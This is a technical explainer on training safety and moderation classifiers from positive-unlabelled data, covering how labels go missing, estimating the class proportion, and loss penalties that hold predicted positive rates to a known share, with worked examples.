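# Training safety classifiers on partly labelled data with a known class proportion

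## Partly labelled safety data and the error of treating blanks as negatives

A safety classifier is a model that separates items that break a safety rule from items that do not. The items may be user prompts, images, forum posts or logs of what an AI agent did. Developers train the model on examples that people have judged, but people have rarely judged the whole data set, so some harmful items are labelled and everything else is blank. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier from labelled positives and unlabelled items, with no labelled negatives. One family of PU methods also uses the known share of positives among all items, and keeps the model's predictions near that share during training.

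From here on, a positive is an item that belongs to the target class, whether or not anyone has labelled it. An unlabelled item has no label for that class and may be positive or negative.

Labels are scarce mainly because harm is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built its text moderation model. In a random sample of the company's traffic, 3.4% of items received any undesired label, 0.17% were hateful and 0.09% concerned self-harm. A reviewer reading at random would read about 1,100 items for each example of self-harm.

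### How labels go missing

Reviewers therefore tend to read what a filter has picked out. At OpenAI, the latest version of the moderation model scored a large random draw of traffic, and labellers received some items taken at random, some with scores above a threshold, and some with scores close to 0.5, where the model was least certain. About 40% of the items chosen this way were undesired, more than ten times the rate in a random sample. This method finds many more examples, but a harmful message that the model scored near zero could reach a labeller only through the random selection, so a platform that leaves out that selection will never label such a message.

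Agent monitoring has the same structure. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, study monitors that raise alarms on agent runs, where reviewers inspect only the first B alarms in a queue and the monitor's own decisions determine which runs carry labels. ("Positive" in their study means a safe run.)

Labels also go missing when an item can break several rules but the annotator checks for only one. For example, an annotator reviewing messages for violence may see one that threatens someone and demeans their religion, mark it as violent, and leave the hate field blank. OpenAI published a moderation test set with gaps of this kind, and its documentation states that a category missing from a record has an unknown label. A training script that fills these gaps with zeros treats unchecked categories as negatives.

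Data is sometimes left partly labelled on purpose. Durand, Mehrasa and Mori (2019), in *Learning a Deep ConvNet for Multi-label Classification with Partial Labels*, compared ways of using a fixed labelling budget for images. They found that labelling a few categories on every image worked better than labelling every category on a few images. One of their data sets was Open Images, a large public collection with 0.9% of its possible labels available for training.

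Finally, an expert who skims a long agent log may mark the first clear violation and stop, leaving later and subtler ones blank. Reviewers are likely to miss some kinds of violation more often than others. In *Named Entity Recognition with Partially Annotated Training Data*, Mayhew, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2019) point out that an annotator marking names of people and places in a language they do not speak may recognise common names and miss uncommon ones. In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) report that image annotators often miss rare classes, and that confirming that something is absent can be harder than noticing that it is present. Neither paper studies safety review, but a reviewer looking for unusual kinds of abuse faces much the same task.

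### Proportions and labelling chances

For example, a platform might hold 10,000 messages, of which 500 are harassing. Reviewers have labelled 260 of the 500, and the other 9,740 messages are blank.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Class proportion, π | Share of all items that are positive | 500 / 10,000 = 5% |
| Labelling rate, c | Share of all positives that carry a label | 260 / 500 = 52% |
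| Labelled share, πc | Share of all items that carry a positive label | 260 / 10,000 = 2.6% |
| Remaining proportion, β | Share of positives among the unlabelled items only | 240 / 9,740 ≈ 2.5% |

The class proportion is also called the class prior or prevalence. Bekker and Davis (2020) write it as α in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, the standard survey of the field.

A developer can read only one of the four values, the 2.6%, directly from the data. Since c = (labelled share) ÷ π, anyone who knows π can work out c, and the reverse, but neither can be worked out from the labels alone. The same 260 labels could come from 260 positives that reviewers caught every one of, from 500 of which they caught about half, or from 2,600 of which they caught a tenth. Any blank could be a negative or a positive that nobody marked. Medical records, one of the survey's examples, have the same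 ambiguity, since a patient with no diagnosis of diabetes may have the disease but never have seen a doctor about it.

Settling the matter therefore requires something from outside the labels, such as an audit sample (a random sample that people label completely) or an assumption about the classes. Some methods assume that the classes are separable, meaning that items with the same features always have the same true label. Moderated text often breaks this assumption. Markov and colleagues give the example of "I will kill you", which counts as violent under OpenAI's rules but may be acceptable in fiction. A classifier given only those four words cannot distinguish the two cases.

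The labelling rate is an average, and it can hide large differences between kinds of positives. The labelling propensity, written e(x), is the chance that a positive with features x gets a label. If reviewers catch nine in ten harassing messages that contain an explicit slur and one in ten that rely on a coded phrase, then e(x) is 0.9 for the former and 0.1 for the latter. The survey gives the consequence as a formula,

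f_l(x) = (e(x) / c) · f₊(x),

where f₊ is the distribution of all positives over the features and f_l is the distribution of the labelled ones. A kind of harassment with twice the average propensity appears twice as often among the labelled examples as it does among all harassment.

Most PU methods assume that no such distortion exists. Under this assumption, called *selected completely at random* (SCAR), every positive has the same chance of getting a label, so e(x) = c for all x. It would hold on the example platform if reviewers read a random 52% of all messages and recorded the harassing ones. The labelled messages would then be a representative sample of all harassing messages.

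Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption*, proposed a weaker condition, *selected at random* (SAR), under which the chance of a label may vary but depends only on the item's observed features. A platform that sends English messages to a large review team and Welsh messages to a single part-time reviewer violates SCAR, but it satisfies SAR if the language is visible in the data and nothing else affects which messages get reviewed. If reviewers also look at the sender's past offences, and the training data contain only the text, SAR fails too.

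Most of the labelling practices above don't fit SCAR well. Filters are more likely to flag harm that resembles what they already catch, and reviewers who skim are more likely to notice obvious harm. Category-by-category labelling can come closer if the platform assigns messages to queues at random. If it assigns them by their most visible harm, the less visible harms will go unlabelled.

### Two distinctions that change the numbers

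"Partial labels" has a second meaning in the literature, and the methods for it do not apply to missing labels. In *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning* (2020), each item comes with a set of candidate labels, exactly one of which is correct. A moderator produces such data by ticking harassment, hate and violence when unable to decide between them. The ticks rule out every other label, which a blank field does not do. Durand and colleagues use "partial labels" to mean that some labels are missing, and warn readers about the other usage.

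It also matters whether the labelled and unlabelled items come from one sample or two. The example platform has one sample in which some labels are missing, which Bekker and Davis call the single-training-set scenario. Their case-control scenario has two separate draws: the developer takes 260 confirmed messages from an archive of past harassment, then collects 10,000 fresh messages and labels none of them. The fresh pool contains harassment at the full rate π, so about 500 positives. In the single sample, reviewers have already taken 260 positives out of the blank pool, and what remains is

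β = π(1 − c) / (1 − πc) = 0.024 / 0.974 ≈ 2.5%.

A developer who confuses the two and applies 5% to the 9,740 blanks asks the model to find 487 harassing messages where only 240 exist. Most methods can handle either scenario, according to the survey, but their derivations differ, and published formulas do not always make clear which scenario applies. Notation can also cause confusion. In *In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026) work with two samples under SCAR and use π for the share of negatives in the unlabelled pool, so a platform with 5% harassment has π = 0.95.

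### Two defaults that fail

Treating blanks as negatives is common because it is the easiest option and lets ordinary training code run unchanged. Bekker and Davis call the assumption naive and note that people often use it although it obviously does not hold. *Leveraging Large-scale Multimedia Datasets to Refine Content Moderation Models* (2022) makes the same point about the large image collections that developers use as a source of harmless pictures. These collections are mostly safe but still contain numerous inappropriate images.

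What the default does to the predicted rate is easiest to see with the simplest possible model, one that gives every message the same probability p of being harassing. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, charges −log p for each item marked positive and −log(1 − p) for each item marked negative. With 260 positives and 9,740 supposed negatives, the total is

−260 log p − 9,740 log(1 − p),

and it is smallest at p = 260 / 10,000. The model learns a rate of 2.6% where the truth is 5%. A more capable model will give different messages different probabilities, but it is fitting the same target: the chance that a message carries a label, which is lower than the chance that it is harassing.

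Under SCAR, the chance of a label is c times the chance of being positive. With c at 52%, a message that is harassing with probability 0.9 gets a score of 0.47. A platform that removes messages scoring above 0.5 will leave it up and remove only those whose true probability exceeds 96%. The messages are still ranked correctly, and dividing every score by c recovers the true probabilities. This correction requires c, and therefore π. Without SCAR, the ranking can also be wrong. Suppose a coded insult is harassing with probability 0.9 and has a propensity of 0.1, while a message with a slur is harassing with probability 0.3 and has a propensity of 0.9. The model will score the insult 0.09 and the message with the slur 0.27.

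The number of wrong labels understates the problem. Only 240 of the 9,740 assumed negatives, or 2.5%, are wrong, but those 240 are 48% of all the harassment in the data, and the loss penalises the model for recognising any of them. Cole and colleagues found the same pattern in their image experiments, where the assumption was right about almost all the unobserved labels but the few false negatives could still reduce performance significantly.

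The opposite default is to drop the blanks and train only on the labelled messages. When all the labels are positive, the constant model's loss reduces to −260 log p, which reaches its minimum of zero at p = 1, where the model calls everything harassment. On the platform, it would flag all 10,000 messages, 9,500 of them wrongly. Training wouldn't push a larger network to do better, because nothing in the data penalises false alarms.

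Dropping blanks is more defensible where reviewers also record negatives, because the model then has examples of both classes to learn from. Durand and colleagues do this with a loss that skips unknown categories and uses both confirmed presences and confirmed absences. But the model still learns the proportion of undesired items in the reviewed set, and a filter may have made that very different from the proportion in the traffic. In OpenAI's comparison, about 40% of the selected items were undesired, compared with 3.4% of the random ones.

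Cole and colleagues also tested a compromise between the two defaults that keeps the blanks as negatives but gives them less weight in the loss. For the constant model on the example platform, full weight yields a rate of 2.6%, half weight 5.1%, a tenth 21%, and zero weight 100%. Half weight happens to give almost exactly the true rate, but nothing in the labels would lead a developer to choose it over a tenth.

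### Holding the rate to a known proportion

A proportion constraint is a term or rule in training that holds the model's predicted positive rate near a given proportion. If the platform knows that about 5% of its messages are harassing, then a model whose predictions average 2.6% or 100% over the 10,000 messages is wrong, and training can push it back towards 5% without anyone labelling another message. The model learns what harassment looks like from the 260 labelled messages, and the proportion implies that roughly 240 more are among the blanks. The constraint alone can't identify those 240, because very many classifiers flag 500 messages including the labelled 260, and all of them satisfy it equally well. Which messages the trained model flags therefore depends on the features and on whatever the labelled examples happen to have in common.

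Gideon Mann and Andrew McCallum proposed a version of this idea in 2007, before the deep networks that now use it, under the names expectation regularization and label regularization. As *Semi-Supervised Collective Classification via Hybrid Label Regularization* (2012) describes it, they added a penalty to the training objective of logistic regression that encourages the predicted class distribution on unlabelled data to resemble an expected one. Their labelled data covered every class, so a developer could compute the expected distribution from them. In PU data every labelled example is positive, so the proportion has to come from somewhere else. By 2010 the two had extended the approach to generalized expectation criteria. *Prediction-Constrained Training for Semi-Supervised Mixture and Topic Models* (2017) places these criteria among methods that use prior knowledge about label distributions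 and penalise models whose predictions on unlabelled data deviate from it.

Constraint-driven learning, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2007, achieves a similar result in a different way. It starts from a small labelled set and alternates between training a model and revising the labels under rules the developer has written. *Alternating Projections for Learning with Expectation Constraints* (2012) cites both lines of work and explains the flaw in an earlier approach, which pushed the model towards confident predictions on unlabelled items. A model can be perfectly confident while giving every item the same label, so that approach could collapse in the same way as training on positives alone.

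A neighbouring field, learning from label proportions, uses no labels on individual items. Its training data come in groups, and the developer knows only the share of positives in each group. For example, the developer might know that 8% of the posts in one forum and 1% in another broke the rules, but not which posts. Differences between the groups then provide much of the information that labelled examples provide in PU learning.

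In 2019, Mayhew and colleagues applied constraint-driven learning to partly annotated text. Their constraint was the share of words that belong to names, which is fairly stable across fully annotated data sets at around 9%, give or take 5 points. Their algorithm starts with the words that annotators marked, lets the model add a few more positives in each round, and stops when the count matches the known share. The main experiments assumed that the true share was known for each data set, but using one value for all of them worked about as well. In 2021, Cole and colleagues applied the idea to images with one positive label each and no confirmed negatives. They trained with losses that constrain the expected number of positive labels.

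## Finding the class proportion

Mayhew and colleagues took their class proportion, π, from text that other people had annotated in full. Developers of safety classifiers seldom have such a data set for their own traffic. They can instead draw an audit sample, which takes reviewing time but needs few assumptions, or estimate π from the labelled positives and unlabelled examples they already hold. The second method needs no further labelling, but it depends on how the classes overlap and how the labels arose.

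Guessing from experience takes less work than either method but is less reliable. In *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, Elkan and Noto (2008) worked with 4,906 unlabelled protein records. Domain knowledge suggested that perhaps 10% belonged to the target class, while a manual search had found 348, or 7.1%.

### Labelling a random sample

Suppose reviewers read 2,000 messages drawn at random and find 10 that break a rule. The estimated proportion is 0.5%, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.24% to 0.92%. For a rare class, the estimate's precision depends on the number of positives found and hardly at all on the number of messages read. With k positives, the margin of error is roughly 2/√k of the estimate, or about 60% when k is 10. A 10% margin would take about 400 positives, which at this rate would mean reading about 80,000 messages.

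Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when harm is rare. If reviewers mark one in every thousand harmless messages as harmful, they add about 2 false positives to the 10 real ones, and the estimate rises to 0.6%.

An existing classifier can make the sample more efficient. Suppose the platform scores all its messages and splits them into the top-scoring 5% and the remaining 95%. Reviewers read 500 messages drawn at random from the top group and find 44 positives, then read 1,500 from the rest and find one. Each group's rate is weighted by the group's share of the traffic:

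π ≈ 0.05 × 44/500 + 0.95 × 1/1,500 = 0.44% + 0.06% = 0.50%.

The reviewers have again read 2,000 messages, but the 95% interval (Bayesian, with a weak prior) is roughly 60% as wide as before, running from about 0.37% to 0.77%. A poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because the messages are drawn at random within each group.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the low-scoring group, where each positive found adds 0.06 percentage points to the estimate. If reviewers had found three positives there instead of one, the estimate would be 0.63%. The audit should include this group even though 1,500 readings produced only one positive, because otherwise it would miss whatever harm the classifier misses.

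Running the classifier over all the traffic and counting its flags is cheaper still, but the count is biased. dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying with Only Positive Training Data*, show that the count is right only when false positives and false negatives happen to cancel out. Take a classifier that catches 80% of harmful messages and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. With a true proportion of 0.5%, it flags 0.4% + 1.99% = 2.39% of the traffic, nearly five times the right figure. The standard correction, adjusted classify and count, reverses the calculation:

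π = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate).

This gives (2.39 − 2) / (80 − 2) = 0.5%, the correct proportion. But the developer has to estimate both error rates from labelled data, and when the class is rare, small errors in those estimates can change the result a lot. If the estimated false positive rate is 2.2%, the corrected proportion falls to 0.24%, and if it is 1.8%, the corrected proportion rises to 0.75%.

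*Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy* (2025) refines the estimate by using the whole range of scores instead of a single threshold. It sorts items into bins by score and fits a Bayesian model to the counts. This produces separate estimates for the sample at hand and for the population it came from. A developer who wants to constrain a model's predictions on 10,000 particular messages needs the estimate for the sample.

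### Why positives and blanks do not settle π

The second route uses no new labels. To show what it can and cannot recover, we divide the example platform's 10,000 messages into three kinds and assume reviewers labelled 52% of the positives in each.

| Kind of message | Harassing | Harmless | Labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit threat | 250 | 0 | 130 |
| Coded phrase | 250 | 750 | 130 |
| Neither | 0 | 8,750 | 0 |
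| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 260 |

The developer sees only the labels and the total number of messages of each kind. There are 250 threats, 130 of them labelled, and 1,000 messages with the coded phrase, 130 of them labelled. Proportions of 5% and 4% both fit these counts. At 4%, 200 threats and 200 coded messages would be harassing, reviewers would have labelled 65% of each, and the other 50 threats would be harmless. Every value from 2.6% to 5% fits, even if the developer knows that the labelling was completely random.

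The general argument is the same. The distribution of all items is a mixture,

p(x) = π f₊(x) + (1 − π) f₋(x),

where f₊ describes the positives and f₋ the negatives. The developer has samples from p and f₊ but none from f₋. As Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, point out, anyone can lower π and move the difference into f₋, and the mixture will match the data equally well. Statisticians call a quantity like this *not identifiable*: more data of the same type will never pin it down.

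The data do set an upper limit on π. In the example π cannot exceed 5%, because half of all harassment consists of threats and there are only 250 threats. Kato, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *Alternate Estimation of a Classifier and the Class-Prior*, define this limit as the largest π for which π f₊(x) never exceeds p(x), and assume that the true proportion equals it. The assumption is correct if some region of the data contains only positives, as the region of threats does here. The usual formal condition, *irreducibility*, is slightly weaker and requires only that the negative distribution is not a mixture containing the positive one. Under irreducibility alone, however, an estimate may approach the true proportion arbitrarily slowly.

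Whether a region of pure positives exists depends on the content and the rules. Suppose 50 of the harmless messages quote threats from novels. The platform then has 300 messages with threats, and the same reasoning gives 3% / 50% = 6%. The developer could not detect this mistake from the labels.

### Three ways to estimate it

Elkan and Noto's method first estimates the labelling rate c, then derives π from it. The developer trains a classifier to separate labelled items from unlabelled ones, so that its score g(x) approximates the chance that an item is labelled. The developer then averages g(x) over labelled positives held out from training. This average estimates c, and dividing the labelled share of the data by it gives π. On simulated data where 20% of the positives were labelled, the method estimated c at 19.3% from only 20 held-out labelled examples.

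The method works because g(x) = c × (chance that x is positive), which equals c for an item that is certainly positive. But a labelled item may share its features with negative items, and then its score is below c. On the example platform, an ideal classifier scores every threat 130/250 = 0.52 and every message with the coded phrase 130/1,000 = 0.13. The average over the labelled positives is 0.325, so the estimate of π is 2.6% / 0.325 = 8%, well above the true 5%. Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest score as the estimate of c, which would give the correct value of 0.52 here. They preferred the average because the highest score depends on a single example and varies much more from sample to sample.

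du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, explain the overestimate from another angle. Their starting point is to multiply the distribution of positives by a trial proportion θ, compare the result with the distribution of all items, and choose the θ that brings the two closest. At the true proportion the ratio θf₊(x) / p(x) equals the chance that x is positive, which is below 1 wherever the classes overlap. Common distance measures treat that shortfall as a bad fit, so they favour a larger θ. In the example, the Pearson divergence (a squared measure of how far the ratio is from 1) is smallest at θ = 8%. The match with Elkan and Noto's figure is no coincidence, because their method amounts to the same kind of fit.

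The remedy is to make the distance infinite wherever the ratio exceeds 1. This penalty rules out a θ of 8%, which would imply 400 threats on a platform that has 250. The ratio for threats reaches 1 at θ = 5%, so the estimate goes no higher. Du Plessis and colleagues derived a closed-form solution for a version based on absolute differences, so the developer can calculate the distance for each trial θ without running an optimiser or estimating either distribution.

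Text and images have far too many features for most methods that compare distributions directly. Garg and colleagues therefore reduce each item to a single score. In their method, best bin estimation, the developer trains a classifier on labelled against unlabelled items and applies it to held-out items of both types. For each possible threshold, the developer divides the share of unlabelled items scoring above it by the share of labelled positives scoring above it. If α is the proportion of positives among the unlabelled items, this ratio equals

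α + (1 − α) × (share of negatives above the threshold) / (share of positives above the threshold).

Apart from sampling noise, the ratio is never below α, and it equals α at any threshold that no negative exceeds. Suppose the platform compares its 260 labelled positives with a fresh pool of 10,000 messages that has the same make-up as the first. At a threshold that only threats pass, 2.5% of the pool and 50% of the labelled positives pass, so the ratio is 5%. If the threshold is lowered to let in the coded phrase, 12.5% of the pool and 100% of the labelled positives pass, so the ratio rises to 12.5%. The developer wants the smallest ratio, but very high thresholds leave so few positives that the ratio becomes noisy. The algorithm therefore adds an allowance for sampling error to each ratio before choosing the threshold.

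A large network can also memorise the unlabelled positives as negatives, which makes its scores unreliable. Garg and colleagues deal with this by alternating between estimation and training. In each round they estimate α, set aside that share of the unlabelled items, choosing those that look most positive, and train on the rest as negatives. With a true proportion of 50%, the alternating version had an average error of 0.8 percentage points on film reviews, compared with 1.1 for best bin estimation alone and 12 for Elkan and Noto's method. On photographs of cats and dogs, the errors were 7.8, 17.6 and 22.6 points respectively. The researchers used true labels to decide when to stop training the two comparison methods, which gave those methods an advantage.

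The method is still in use. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses it to estimate prevalence, though its training method can use an estimate from any PU estimator.

### What biased labelling does to the estimate

All three methods rely on SCAR. Suppose instead that reviewers label 225 of the 250 threats but only 35 of the 250 harassing messages that use the coded phrase. They have still labelled 260 messages, and c is still 52%, but threats now make up 87% of the labelled examples. Best bin estimation on a fresh pool gives 2.5% / 87% = 2.9%. The calculation assumes that reviewers catch coded harassment as often as threats, so the estimate leaves out most of the coded harassment.

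The estimate can also be too high. If reviewers label 35 threats and 225 coded messages, perhaps because an automatic filter deals with threats before anyone sees them, the estimate rises to 11.6%. The table compares the cases, all with a true proportion of 5%.

| Situation | Elkan and Noto's average | Penalised matching or best bin |
|---|---|---|
| Random labelling, threats always harassing | 8.0% | 5.0% |
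| Random labelling, 50 harmless threats | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| Threats labelled more often | 3.3% | 2.9% |
| Coded phrases labelled more often | 12.2% | 11.6% |

These figures assume unlimited data and ideal classifiers, so collecting more messages would not improve them. The two kinds of error can also offset each other. When threats are labelled more often, Elkan and Noto's method comes slightly closer to the truth than the better-founded methods, but only because its usual overestimate cancels part of the underestimate.

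A method that assumes all the labels are correct will overestimate π if some labelled positives are really negatives. For example, if a tenth of the messages marked as harassing are harmless, it will estimate a true 5% as 5 / 0.9 = 5.6%. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, estimate the share of wrong labels along with π, but they need a stronger condition, that neither class's distribution is a mixture containing the other's.

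### Newer estimators and rare classes

*Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (Hirose, Narahara and Kanamori, 2026) describes an estimator that does not need a region of pure positives. It uses two features that are unrelated within one class. Among harmless messages, for example, the wording might be unrelated to the age of the sender's account. In the full pool the two would be related, because harassers differ from other users in both. The estimator looks for the share of positives that, when subtracted from the pool, leaves the two features unrelated. A developer can also test the independence assumption without negative labels, which is generally difficult to do for irreducibility.

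To compare methods, Hirose and colleagues moved a fifth of the positives into the negative class, so that no region was pure. Across four data sets, their method's average errors ranged from 1.3 to 5.3 percentage points, while three older methods had errors between 2.7 and 15.2. They also constructed the data to satisfy their own assumption, which favours their method.

Other papers address narrower gaps:

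- *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model* (2025) proves that, under SCAR and a particular model of how the classes differ, the error in π approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows. This gives a basis for confidence intervals, which most PU estimators lack.
- Mielniczuk, Rejchel and Teisseyre (2025), in *Prior Shift Estimation for Positive Unlabeled Data*, estimate π for a new unlabelled sample whose proportion may differ from that of the original data, with an error bound that a developer can calculate.
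- *Active learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (2026) spends some labelling effort on estimating c. The algorithm finds items that every classifier still under consideration marks as positive, requests labels for them, and takes the share that come back labelled.

These results give little reassurance that the methods work when harm is rare. Hirose and colleagues compared the methods at true proportions of 20%, 50% and 70%, Kato and colleagues at 20% to 80%, and Garg and colleagues' main comparison used 50%. An error of one percentage point is small when the true proportion is 50%, but at 0.5% it is twice the true proportion. Kato and colleagues had difficulty even at 20%. Their method trains a classifier with an assumed π, averages its predictions to get a new π, and repeats. When they started from 90% and the true proportion was 20%, the classifier tended to label everything positive,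 and they had to add a rule that restarts the procedure from a lower value.

Estimating the proportion of a rare class from PU data takes a lot of data. With 10,000 unlabelled messages, 260 held-out positives and half of all positives above the threshold, Garg and colleagues' 95% confidence bound is about 3.9 percentage points on either side of an estimate of 5%. This is a worst-case guarantee and the typical error would be smaller, but the bound is almost uninformative for a class at 0.5%. A random sample is therefore the safer source of π for rare harms. An estimate from PU data is more useful as a check on the sample, since a large gap between the two estimates suggests biased labelling or classes that overlap everywhere.

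### From all items to the unlabelled ones

A developer who has π may still need β, because many training methods apply the constraint only to the unlabelled items. Shukla, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Approach to Count-Based Weakly-Supervised Learning*, derive the conversion formula given earlier from Bayes' rule. A positive stays unlabelled with probability 1 − c, and the unlabelled share of all items is 1 − cπ, so

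β = p(unlabelled | positive) × p(positive) / p(unlabelled) = (1 − c)π / (1 − cπ).

For the example platform this gives 2.46%, in line with the direct count. Shukla and colleagues assume SCAR when they state the result, but the arithmetic uses only the overall labelling rate, so it holds however reviewers chose what to label. SCAR matters when the developer has to estimate π or c from the PU data.

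Using π in place of β overstates the proportion of positives among the unlabelled examples by a factor of (1 − cπ) / (1 − c), which depends mostly on c, the share of positives that reviewers have labelled. When π is 5%, the factor is 1.1 if reviewers have labelled 10% of the positives, 2.0 if they have labelled 52%, and 9.6 if they have labelled 90%. The error is therefore largest on platforms that have labelled most of their harmful content.

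Some estimators return π and others return β. Garg and colleagues define their proportion over the unlabelled items. Their method, best bin estimation, gives (120 / 9,740) / 50% = 2.46% when applied to the platform's 9,740 blanks, which include 120 threats. This is already β, so converting it would make it too small. The same method gives π when applied to a fresh pool that nobody has labelled.

The conversion also works in reverse, and this can make an audit cheaper. If the existing positive labels are reliable, reviewers don't need to read those items again. They can sample only the blanks to estimate β, and the developer can then calculate

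π = labelled share + β × unlabelled share = 2.6% + 2.46% × 97.4% = 5%.

With 2,000 messages read, the standard error of π is 0.34 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for a random sample of everything.

### Several categories at once

In multi-label data, where one item can belong to several categories, each category has its own proportion. Counting the positive labels in each category doesn't reliably give these proportions, because the counts mostly reflect what annotators were asked about or happened to notice. *Multi-label Classification with Partial Annotations using Class-aware Selective Loss* (Ben-Baruch, Ridnik and colleagues, 2021) gives examples from Open Images, which has 9 million training images, 9,600 classes and an average of about seven labels per image. Annotators marked "Black" in only 1,688 images, or 0.02% of the total, though the colour probably appears in most of them.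 "Boat" and "Snow" each have more than 100,000 labels. "Human face" is labelled in 327,899 images and "Lip" in 1,121.

LVIS and COCO use the same images, so their labels can be compared directly. LVIS is partly labelled and has "Person" marked in 1,928 images. COCO is fully annotated, and people appear in 55% of its images.

The number of labels in a category is proportional to cπ, and c varies between categories. If moderators often leave a category unticked when it applies, its c is low and its label count makes it look rarer than it is. Ranking categories by label count can therefore put them in the wrong order of frequency.

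Ben-Baruch and colleagues estimate class frequencies by training a temporary model on only the known labels and running it on a representative set of images. They use the estimates to identify common classes, then leave the missing labels for those classes out of the loss. A rough estimate is enough for this. Using the same method to set π for a proportion constraint is riskier, because the model learns from whatever mix of positives and negatives the annotators chose to record, and counting its predictions introduces the same bias as counting any other classifier's output.

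A random sample avoids the problem if reviewers check every message for every category, since each reading then counts towards all the proportions. The rarest category determines how large the sample must be. At the rates in OpenAI's traffic, 2,000 random messages would contain about 68 undesired ones in total, but only three or four hateful messages and about two concerning self-harm. Sampling by score can help here too if the platform uses a separate score for each category, because a message that scores low for violence may score high for self-harm.

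## Adding a penalty when the predicted positive rate is wrong

A developer who knows the class proportion can write it into the training loss, which then has two parts:

total loss = loss on the labelled positives + λ × penalty for a wrong predicted rate.

The first part of the loss is usually the average of −log f(x) over the labelled positives, where f(x) is the model's probability that message x is harassing. The predicted rate is the average of f(x) over the unlabelled messages or, in some methods, over all messages. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for a wrong rate relative to the penalty for missing a labelled positive.

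Mayhew and colleagues' round-by-round method uses a rule instead of a penalty. After each round, an integer program relabels every word to fit the model's scores as well as possible. It must keep the share of names within a narrow band and retain at least 99% as many names as the annotators marked. A penalty controls the share of names within a single training run. Effland and Collins (2021) compared the two approaches on one type of data in *Partially Supervised Named Entity Recognition via the Expected Entity Ratio Loss*, and training with a penalty was 7.6 times faster on average.

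### Penalties on the average

The simplest penalties compare two numbers, the model's average prediction and the known proportion. Bepler, Morin and colleagues (2018), in *Positive-unlabeled convolutional neural networks for particle picking in cryoelectron micrographs*, used one to find protein particles in noisy microscope images, where researchers mark some particles and leave the rest blank. Their program is called Topaz. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they match:

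KL(p̂ ‖ β) = p̂ log(p̂ / β) + (1 − p̂) log((1 − p̂) / (1 − β)).

Here p̂ is the average prediction over the unlabelled items, and β is the remaining proportion, which is π in the paper. The method is a form of Mann and McCallum's generalized expectation criteria. Bepler and colleagues took the weight λ = 10 from Mann and McCallum.

Effland and Collins's loss allows for uncertainty about the proportion. They train a model to tag the words that belong to names, with the loss

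L = L_p + λ_u · max(0, |ρ − ρ̂| − γ).

L_p is the negative log-probability of the tags that annotators supplied. It is calculated by summing the model's probabilities for all taggings that agree with those tags, so an untagged word counts as neither a name nor a non-name. The known share of words in names is ρ, the model's expected share is ρ̂, and γ is a margin of error. The penalty is zero when the gap between ρ̂ and ρ is smaller than γ, and it increases linearly beyond that. Since ρ̂ covers all words, including the labelled ones, the matching target on the example platform is π = 5%, not β = 2.46%. Effland and Collins prove that this loss recovers the true tags under certain conditions.

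For their images with one positive label each, Cole and colleagues use expected-positive regularisation, which adds the penalty

((k̂ − k) / L)²,

where k is the expected number of positive categories per image, k̂ is the model's average in the current batch, and L is the number of categories. Since k is the sum of all the class proportions, the penalty controls only the total. A moderation model could predict too much violence and too little self-harm and still match k. A platform that knows each category's proportion can avoid this by using a separate penalty for each.

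On its own, this penalty did no better overall than treating missing labels as negatives. Cole and colleagues then added a table of estimated labels, one for every image and category. Training moves the classifier's predictions and the estimates towards each other, and both must fit the known labels and the expected number of positives. With a linear classifier on fixed image features, this version beat the simple penalty on three of four data sets.

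Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Dist-PU*, derive their penalty from the classifier's error rate. Suppose a fresh pool of 10,000 messages contains 500 harassing ones, and a classifier misses 100 of them and wrongly flags 150 others. It makes 250 errors, a rate of 2.5%, and flags 550 messages. The same error rate follows from a formula that needs no labelled negatives:

error rate = 2π × miss rate + flagged share − π = 2 × 5% × 20% + 5.5% − 5% = 2.5%.

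Under SCAR, the developer can estimate the miss rate from labelled positives. Early in training, however, the flagged share may fall below π, and minimising the formula could then push it lower still. Zhao and colleagues therefore use absolute values. They also replace yes-or-no flags with the model's scores, because a hard decision has no useful gradient:

2π · |mean score of labelled positives − 1| + |mean score of unlabelled items − π|.

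The second term assumes a fresh unlabelled pool. A developer with a single partly labelled sample can instead average over all its messages, or average over only the unlabelled ones and use β in that term.

*Positive-Unlabeled Learning With Label Distribution Alignment* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduces PULDA, the successor to Dist-PU. PULDA adds *functional margins*, which measure how far an item's score lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. It also estimates the class proportion as part of training, and uses a running average to work with small batches.

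The choice of penalty matters more when positives are rare. The table gives the penalty for four wrong predicted positive rates on the platform's unlabelled examples, where the correct rate is 2.46%.

| Predicted rate | KL(p̂ ‖ β) | KL(β ‖ p̂) | Absolute difference | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.025 | infinite | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| 1.23% (half) | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.012 | 0.0002 |
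| 4.93% (double) | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.025 | 0.0006 |
| 100% | 3.7 | infinite | 0.98 | 0.95 |

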